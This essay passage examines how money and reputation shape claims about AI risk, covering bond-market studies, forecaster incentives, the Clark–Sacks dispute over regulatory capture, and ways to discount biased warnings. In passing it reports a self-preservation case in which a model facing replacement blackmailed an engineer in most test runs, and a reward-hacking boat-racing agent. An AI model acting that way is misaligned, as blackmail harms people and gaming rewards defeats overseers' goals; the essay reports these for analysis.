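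Other economists doubt that rates would rise even in the extreme cases. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents the objection that the effect depends on the kind of growth. For instance, if AI brings treatments that nobody can buy today at any price, people might save more to afford them. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In Maresca's model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. This can happen if most of the gains go to owners of risky assets, because the households that buy safe bonds then expect to be poorer.

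The evidence on how bonds react to AI news favours the doubters, at least on which way interest rates move. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 releases of major models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the releases after which Metaculus forecasters brought forward their predicted date for general AI.

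On the standard model, falling rates mean that each release made investors expect slower growth or a less extreme future. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have cut the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, whether extinction or unlimited plenty, by 0.098 percentage points. If nothing reversed those cuts, thirty releases would lower that probability by nearly three points, which is hard to believe. Besides Maresca's explanation, they discuss two others. AI may make wealthy savers richer and so increase demand for safe assets, or it may improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. They can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right. Investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, but nobody can yet tell from bond prices whether they are hopeful or afraid.

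Shapira admits that Cowen has a point about interest rates. He may have conceded too early.

### Standing out and fitting in

Most people who talk about AI risk in public never bet on it, and their main stake is their reputation. Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Using Isaiah Berlin's terms, he called experts who explain everything by one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas "foxes". The hedgehogs were more confident and less accurate than the foxes, but journalists sought them out more. The better-known experts in the study also tended to forecast worse.

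Forecasters can gain by publishing predictions they don't believe. Suppose 20 economists all think there is a 10% chance of a recession, and those who turn out to be right split the credit equally. If 19 of them predict no recession, each has a 90% chance of a nineteenth of the credit, which averages 4.7%. The twentieth can predict a recession and have a 10% chance of all the credit, which is worth about twice as much. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum found a pattern like this in 1999. Independent forecasters, who depend on publicity, strayed further from the consensus than forecasters who worked for banks and manufacturers.

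Other forecasters do better by agreeing with their peers. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon reported in 2000 that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making bold forecasts, and that the inexperienced analysts' forecasts stayed closer to the consensus.

Both pressures probably affect forecasts about AI. An unknown commentator will get more attention by putting the risk at 90%, or by calling it "ridiculous", than by putting it at 7%. A junior researcher at a safety organisation may hesitate to tell her colleagues that her estimate is 0.1%, and a young engineer whose colleagues laugh at "doomers" may keep quiet about his 20%. Cowen suspects a similar pressure among the worriers, whose dramatic fears he calls "the social glue that bonds my in-group together". He offers no evidence for this, and shared views bond groups of optimists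 too. The economists could detect shading because they could regularly compare forecasts of recessions and company profits with what happened, but nobody can do this for p(doom).

### Who gains from which answer

Money gives people on every side some reason to prefer a particular answer.

| Group | What they stand to gain | The answer that suits them |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff of AI companies | Shares, salaries | AI will be very powerful, and its makers can manage it |
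| Investors and chipmakers | Returns, sales | AI will transform the economy, and governments should not slow it |
| Safety researchers and campaigners | Grants, jobs, influence | The danger is serious, and more research or regulation can reduce it |
| Authors, podcasters and newsletter writers | Sales, subscribers | Anything striking |

The financial stakes are largest at the AI companies. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of their shares to investors. Yglesias recalls that the best advice he ignored was to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. Shapira links to a report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed out of giving a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. That autumn, the technology investors who host the *All-In* podcast discussed whether Anthropic's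 planned public share sale was at risk. Leaving aside the accusation of regulatory capture, a chief executive who calls for slower progress just before such a sale seems to be acting against his financial interest.

Philanthropists spend far less on safety research than companies spend on building AI. Halperin mentions a single Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. But a researcher whose whole salary comes from one foundation may depend on it more than an engineer at an AI company depends on his shares, since the engineer could easily find another job. Open Philanthropy has paid for much of the work on AI risk, including the adversarial collaboration. The interests also overlap, since Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic.

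Few of these people have a financial reason to give the most extreme answers. A safety researcher who put the risk at 0.01% would undermine the case for his own job, and so would one who put it at 99.9% and called research hopeless. An AI company gains nothing by persuading customers that its product is weak. Both benefit most when people believe that AI is powerful and dangerous but that people like them can manage it. Writers and podcasters have a different incentive, because certainty attracts an audience. Yudkowsky and Soares profit from a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, though Pinker has also sold many copies of books in which he argues that life is getting better.

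Even a person's investments can be hard to interpret. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes a model in which people buy AI shares because they fear AI will take their jobs, since the shares would rise just when their wages fell. AI agents generated nearly all of the paper, and Chen says one of its propositions is wrong, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. But the idea is sensible, and it means someone who worries about AI and owns Nvidia shares isn't necessarily a hypocrite.

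### How large the bias could be

The best measurements of how money affects expert conclusions come from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and his colleagues combined 75 studies comparing industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion that favoured the sponsor's product. If 60% of the other studies were favourable, about 80% of the sponsored ones would be.

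The effect can be much larger when companies compete directly. In 2006, Stephan Heres and his colleagues reviewed trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In 90% of the 33 manufacturer-funded trials, the overall result favoured the funder's own drug. Trials comparing olanzapine with risperidone favoured whichever drug the funder made.

Hardly any of this requires fraud. Lundh's team found that sponsored studies were no worse than others on most standard measures of quality. But a company can still test its drug against a weak dose of a rival, or publish only the trials that went well. Part of the gap may arise simply because companies prefer to pay for trials they expect to succeed.

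An opinion about extinction leaves more room for such influence than a drug trial does. A trial follows a written plan and records whether patients recover, while a researcher choosing between 2% and 20% relies mostly on her own judgement. But a drug company designs the trial and often owns the data, and no AI company has that much control over what its employees believe. Hubinger and Nanda, for example, both work for AI companies and put the risk of extinction at 10% or more.

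In AI, researchers have measured who receives money but not how it affects the recipients' estimates. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at AI professors at four leading universities and reported in 2021 that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. Pay could explain the differences Field found between industry, academia and safety research, but so could the kinds of people who chose each career, and his survey can't separate the two.

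A better study would follow the same people over time. AI companies let employees sell shares on particular dates, so researchers could ask employees in confidence for their p(doom) a month before and a month after a large sale, and compare the changes with those among colleagues who had no shares to sell. If the sellers' estimates rose more than their colleagues' did, new evidence about AI would be an unlikely explanation, because both groups would have seen it. The same design would work for safety researchers before and after they learn whether a foundation has renewed their grants.

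## How to judge claims that a warning hides an agenda

Nobody has published such a study, so people who suspect a hidden motive have to argue from what a speaker owns, says and asks governments to do. One unusually well-documented accusation of this kind began with a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and a reply from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI.

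### A speech and an accusation

Clark published the speech in his newsletter in October 2025, as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, the light reveals a real creature, and some people are spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that it is only clothes. He calls himself an optimist because he expects AI to advance very far and thinks people can align it, but he also says he is "deeply afraid".

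Clark gives several reasons for the fear. In 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, they wrote about an AI that had learned to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, it kept circling one spot, crashing and catching fire, because that earned more points. Clark thinks a language model trained to seem helpful has the same problem. He adds that Anthropic's latest model sometimes acts as though it knows it is a tool, and that AI systems have begun to write some of the code for their successors. His requests are mild. He wants companies to listen to the public more, and he wants the public to force them to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned models. But he also says that a public crisis makes it easier for politicians to justify more ambitious measures, which a suspicious reader might take as a plan.

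Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article in his favour, quotes him making a similar charge in May 2025. He granted then that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but said Anthropic hyped them beyond the evidence because "there is an agenda here".

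A week after the post on X, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them made no sense. He listed the Trump policies Anthropic had supported and the one it had opposed, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had also rejected by 99 votes to 1. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes a defence by Hoffman, an investor whose own firm has put money into Anthropic. Albergotti (2025) wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that years of weighing corporate claims had convinced him that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". A reporter's impression is some evidence, but a sceptic has no way to check it.

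The quarrel resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks said that a federal agency testing models before release would be a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help their smaller competitors. Sacks was not persuaded, arguing that rich industries often talk governments into writing the rules they want (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*, 2026).

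Both men made general claims about regulation, and each is true of some laws. Whether Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture depends on which laws it has supported.

### What a capture motive predicts

A company that frightens people in order to hobble its rivals should behave differently from one that means what it says.

| | If the aim is capture | If the fear is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the rules it supports | Mostly smaller rivals | Mostly the makers of the most capable models, including itself |
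| When its leaders began to warn | Once they had a market to protect | Possibly long before |
| Rules that burden the company | It resists them | It accepts them if they reduce the danger |
| A federal law that overrides state laws | It wants one even if the federal standard is weak | It wants one only if the standard is strong |

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, is the law that best fits Sacks's complaint about the states. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million. Suppose complying costs $10 million a year, an invented figure. That would be about 0.14% of Anthropic's revenue, then running at $7 billion a year, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million. The start-up pays nothing because it is exempt, but without the exemption the law would have been a fairly good weapon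 against small rivals. Amodei says in his statement that Anthropic supported the exemption and had proposed an early version of it.

Sacks could reply that a start-up would face the cost as soon as its revenue passed $500 million, when $10 million would be 2% of revenue. He could also make the more serious point that many states passing different laws would burden everyone. But Anthropic has said it would prefer a single federal law, and a company trying to slow its rivals down with paperwork would have less reason to want one.

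An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was stricter and would have covered smaller companies, so Anthropic should have welcomed it if it wanted heavy rules to hurt competitors. Instead, Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then told the governor, who vetoed it, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei now says that Anthropic was "ambivalent" about the bill and had objected to the lower threshold. This counts against Sacks's account, but it also doesn't show that Anthropic was very eager to be regulated.

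The timing also suggests that the fear was sincere. Clark and Amodei wrote about the boat roughly four years before they founded Anthropic, when they had no commercial product to protect. This is evidence against the claim that they invented the fear, but they could still be exploiting it now.

Some of Anthropic's positions do suit its business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading developer that refused to sign a letter, organised by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, against restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free alternatives threaten its sales. But Google and OpenAI signed, although they also depend on closed models. Anthropic has also lobbied for limits on chip exports to China, which would slow some of its cheapest competitors, but it gives up revenue by refusing to sell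 to companies under Chinese control. When the White House flagged a security weakness in Anthropic's models in summer 2026, the company disputed how serious it was. The government then imposed export controls that took two of the models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic may have been right, but it played down a danger when admitting it could have cost it money.

Testing before release is harder to classify. As Sacks fears, a long queue for testing would hurt a company that needs to launch this month more than one with billions in revenue. Amodei says the tests he supports would be more rigorous for the most advanced models, which would help companies that are catching up. Kahn accepts that large firms usually find it easier to comply with rules, but points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The effect on AI companies would depend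 on how long the tests took and whether small developers had to take them.

Companies' political spending does not suggest that the industry is united in seeking regulation. In October 2025 Gizmodo cited reports that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into political funds promoting AI, and that Anthropic had spent $910,000 on lobbying. The first figure covers political funds and the second covers lobbying, so they are not directly comparable. But even counting the $20 million that Anthropic later gave to a group supporting candidates who favour AI safeguards, far more of the known money came from people who wanted lighter rules.

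Writing from the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest a different financial motive in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*. They say OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are burning through so much cash. If every company slowed down, each could spend less on training without falling behind the others. That would plausibly benefit a company running short of money, but the theory fits Anthropic less well. Kahn cites a report that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in its latest quarter and made an operating profit by its own adjusted measure.

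### Bootleggers and Baptists

Judging by the record so far, the company's leaders seem sincerely worried and also seem to want to make money. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how such motives combine. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited because they could sell alcohol while the legal shops were closed. A politician could satisfy both groups while talking only about morality.

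Yandle's idea is often used to discredit regulation, but a bootlegger's profits don't show that the Baptists are wrong about drink. The profits are a reason to read the details of the law. In 1977, for example, Congress tightened the rules on pollution from coal in a way that led power stations to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned cleaner coal from the West. This protected mines in the East that produced dirtier coal. The pollution was real, but a law written only to reduce it could have done so more cheaply.

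Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in 2023. He used "Baptists" for the true believers in AI risk and "bootleggers" for the chief executives who wanted protection from competition, and warned that bootleggers usually win. One person can also be both. Amodei, for example, may fear superintelligence and also notice that a particular rule would help Anthropic, and he may not know how much each influences him.

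In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices leaked. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" on the defensive. The draft would have overridden some state laws, as would the ban Anthropic opposed in 2025. It also defined a catastrophic incident as one that kills at least 50 people, according to Dir.bg's *Вашингтон към лидерите на ИИ индустрията*. This threshold is weak evidence that Anthropic had changed its mind, because SB 53 uses a similar number.

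The override matters more. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company had always accepted an override in exchange for a very strong national standard. He said the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and kept their ordinary liability law. It would also let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model. He promised to make the states' role clearer. Mowshowitz quotes this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects it because he thinks the proposed standard was far too weak to justify the override.

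Mowshowitz and Sacks accuse Anthropic of opposite things. Sacks thinks the company wants rules so strict that no one else can comply, while Mowshowitz thinks it would settle for rules too weak to restrain it. The draft gives little support to Sacks's accusation and a good deal to Mowshowitz's, though it may have been a clumsy attempt to find something Congress would pass. But if Anthropic later supports a national law that overrides state laws and demands little in return, that would be strong evidence that commercial interests are shaping its policy.

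### Marketing and hoax

Other critics think companies issue warnings to advertise their products. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom and promises of paradise are two forms of the same hype, because both persuade people that the product is enormously powerful, and so presumably able to do a company's routine work.

This theory predicts that companies will publicise impressive dangers and keep embarrassing ones quiet. Anthropic published a test in which one of its models, facing replacement, tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs. Publishing the result may have advertised the model's cunning, but it also gave opponents an argument against the company. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) cites the result as a reason why Anthropic has no business lecturing anyone on responsible AI.

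The theory also predicts that companies will stop warning people when doing so hurts business. According to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), AI's leaders had become "a monumental political liability" in Washington by October 2026. Dir.bg reports that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of causing panic, and Baker blames Amodei's warnings for public hostility to data centres, which Anthropic needs. But a product that alarms senators may still appeal to customers, and Anthropic's revenue grew quickly throughout this period. Bender and Hanna are probably right that talk of danger sometimes helps sales, but it would be hard to explain the warnings of Hinton, or of researchers with nothing to sell, in that way.

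Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", timed for the election season and aimed at open-source AI. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Donald Trump went much further. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and put them on a list of hoaxes with climate change and the investigation into Russian interference.

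A hoax requires people who know that what they are saying is false. Thousands of researchers had told AI Impacts about their concerns in 2023, long before this election, and most of them had nothing to gain from it. The Hugging Face attack had a victim outside OpenAI and investigators from two other organisations. Two months after Trump's remarks, his own task force met to discuss how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report attacks by AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. This evidence rules out the claim that the whole thing is invented, though it doesn't show that AI will cause extinction.

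Trump's charge also conflicts with that of his former adviser Sacks, because the same rule can't both cripple and enrich the same company. Basu reports that Trump asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies, while Sacks says the regulations would enrich them.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

It is easier to test the claim that talk of extinction diverts attention from the damage AI does now. Hanna and Bender made that claim in Scientific American in 2023. A Nature editorial that year also complained of "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". *Big bang, low bar* quotes that complaint and disputes it.

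*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each kind was within ten years and how much it would matter.

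The table compares people who read about existential threats with the control group. If such stories distract people, the last three rows should be negative.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
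| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | –0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

"Not significant" here means that the difference could easily be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses tested. Only the –0.42 result looks like distraction, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. People in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

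The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could call every risk serious. Newspapers and foundations have to choose, because front-page space or grant money given to one risk can't also go to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

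There is less evidence about institutions. In autumn 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk, and two weeks later signed a law protecting children and other users of companion chatbots. This shows that a legislature can address both in one session, but not what it would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would compare how foundations and regulators divided their budgets before and after public concern about extinction rose in 2023.

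### Playing down danger for profit

Clark makes the same kind of accusation against the other side with his line about "tremendous amounts of money". Sacks is a venture capitalist, and light regulation would probably suit many of the companies that investors like him own. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president have provided much of the money for Leading the Future, the industry-friendly political fund.

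Investors who play down the danger only for profit should oppose any binding rule, however light, while people who sincerely think the risk is small should still accept precautions that impose little burden. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws fits the profit motive fairly well, because it would have blocked state rules regardless of their content and put nothing in their place. But it also fits a sincere belief that fifty different sets of rules would be worse than none.

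Sacks's statements are mixed. He opposes a testing agency because he expects it to slow American companies while China continues. But in September 2026 he said of advanced AI, "If you can't control it, then don't do it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Taken literally, this is stricter than most of what Anthropic has asked for. If he supported some way of checking whether companies can control their models, it would be much harder to accuse him of caring only about returns.

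### Mr Bulver's discovery

Even if somebody proved that Amodei's motives were entirely commercial, it would not follow that AI is safe. That inference would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim true or false by where it came from.

In the 1940s, C. S. Lewis named one form of this mistake Bulverism, after an imaginary boy called Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone. He can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how the opponent came to be wrong.

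He also described what to do instead, using the example of a man who believes he has a large balance at the bank. If you suspect wishful thinking, the way to find out is to go through his accounts. If the sums are right, his wishes don't matter. His wishes may explain an error, but only once checking the sums has revealed one.

Nobody can check every claim about AI for themselves. Outsiders rely partly on what company insiders tell them, so a speaker's interests are relevant to whether they should believe him. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote several books on personal attacks in argument, held that it is reasonable to raise a speaker's bias when the listener has to take his word for something. It doesn't matter who paid a mathematician if anyone can check his proof, but a jury that relies on a witness's testimony should know if someone paid him. Even then, Walton thought, evidence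 of bias is a reason to ask more questions and does not refute the testimony.

Clark's speech contains both sorts of material. Anyone can watch the boat going round in circles, read Anthropic's published tests and decide whether the comparison with language models is a good one. Sacks's accusation has no bearing on that. But Clark's statement that he is sure the thing in the dark "is coming to life" is the impression of a man who works with these systems and owns part of the company that makes them, so it is fair to discount it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* asks for "a modicum of skepticism" about Amodei because he has so much money at stake. That request is reasonable and much more modest than calling him a fraud.

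### How much to discount

A likelihood ratio shows how large the discount should be. Suppose a listener puts the risk at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, before hearing a warning. Suppose also that a knowledgeable person with nothing to gain would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 makes them even, so her warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50%.

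Someone who profits from alarm might warn 60% of the time even if there were no danger. The ratio is then only 1.5, and the estimate rises to about 14%. The table adds other cases, including people who profit from calm.

| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from someone with nothing to gain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
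| A warning from someone who gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| A warning the speaker would give regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Reassurance from someone who gains by reassuring | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7% |
| A warning from someone who gains by reassuring | 0.4 | 0.1 | 31% |

A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, as in the third row, but the estimate then stays at 10% because whatever evidence supported that figure is still there. A listener who now thinks AI is safe has mistakenly counted the worthless warning as evidence of safety.

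The listener usually doesn't know the speaker's motive. If she thinks Amodei is equally likely to be like the person in the first row or the second, the chance of a false warning is 35%, the average of 10% and 60%, and her estimate should rise to about 22%. She should also avoid counting the same motive several times. Five independent warnings from people like the one in the second row would raise her estimate to 46%, but warnings from five executives with shares in the same company are hardly independent.

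The same person can belong in different rows for different claims. Amodei's predictions of very powerful AI help sell Anthropic's shares, while his call for a slowdown risked lowering their price. A listener can therefore reasonably give the call more weight than the predictions.

### What a sacrifice proves

People can also show that they mean what they say by making a sacrifice that an insincere person would not find worthwhile, which economists call a costly signal. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let him keep them. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares there had vested, so he gave up his right to them.

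Suppose a listener thinks an employee who warns of disaster is as likely to be insincere as sincere. If one sincere employee in ten would give up his shares, and only one insincere employee in 200, then giving them up raises the chance that he is sincere to about 95%. Wilcox objects that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. But a sincere man who thought everyone might die would also want publicity, so the firm's involvement hardly affects the estimate. The estimate would change more if Coxon expected fame to earn him more than the shares, because leaving would then have cost him nothing.

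Such a sacrifice can show only that a person is sincere. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transport worker in New York, was clearly sincere when he spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements announcing that the Day of Judgement would begin on 21 May 2011.

A sincere warning is weaker evidence the more often sincere people are wrong. In the first row of the table, they gave false warnings only 10% of the time. If half of them would come to believe in the danger even when there was none, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and the warning would raise the estimate from 10% to about 17%. The public also hears mainly from those who resign. Among the thousands who work at these companies, a few would probably be frightened enough to leave whether or not the danger was real, while those who studied the matter and felt reassured would stay and get no news coverage.

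Companies find it harder to send such signals. Sacks told CBS News that it made no sense for Amodei to run a company building something he thinks could end humanity. Liron Shapira, who is far more worried than Sacks, made a similar complaint in 2025. He accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere, but thinks that by building AI they make it seem acceptable for everyone else to build it. Amodei's defence is that others would build it anyway, with less care. This may be true, but someone who only wanted to be rich would say the same. Even Amodei's call for a slowdown turned out to cost little. Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Wilcox, though Amodei could not have been sure of that when he called for the slowdown.

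### Seeing bias in other people

Clark and Sacks each think money explains what the other side says. Psychologists would expect this. In a study of what they called the bias blind spot, Emily Pronin and her colleagues asked students to compare themselves with their peers, and most rated themselves better than average. The researchers then explained that people tend to do this, but about three-quarters of those who had done it still said their ratings were accurate or too modest. Intelligence doesn't seem to help, since Richard West and his colleagues found in 2012 that people who did better on reasoning tests were no less prone to the blind spot.

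People also overestimate how far self-interest drives others. In 1998 Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood. About 73% said they would for $15 and 63% said they would for nothing, but the students had guessed that payment would roughly double the number of volunteers. If people make the same mistake when judging claims about AI, readers who know that Clark owns shares in Anthropic, or that Sacks invests in start-ups, will tend to discount the two men's claims too much.

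Disagreement itself makes people look biased. Kathleen Kennedy and Pronin reported in 2008 that the more people disagreed with someone, the more biased they thought that person was, and that seeing the person as biased made them more inclined to fight than to cooperate. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes this happening between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who fear losing control of it. The first group accuses the second of elitism and conflicts of interest. The second complains that it gets pejoratives instead of arguments, and some of its members have dismissed the first group's concerns as a quest for status. The paper traces much of the mistrust to disagreement about how likely rogue AI is. Someone who thinks it almost impossible will find it hard to believe that any intelligent person is honestly afraid of it.

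A sceptic may decide that Amodei has an agenda because his warnings seem incredible, and then cite the agenda as a reason not to believe them. This counts one opinion twice. The accusation is a further reason for doubt only if it rests on separate evidence, such as the text of a bill or a record of payments. A person who thinks she has such evidence can test it by asking whether the same kind of evidence would convince her that someone on her own side was biased. Hoffman's investment in Anthropic and Sacks's career as an investor are facts of much the same kind, but few people in this dispute mention both.
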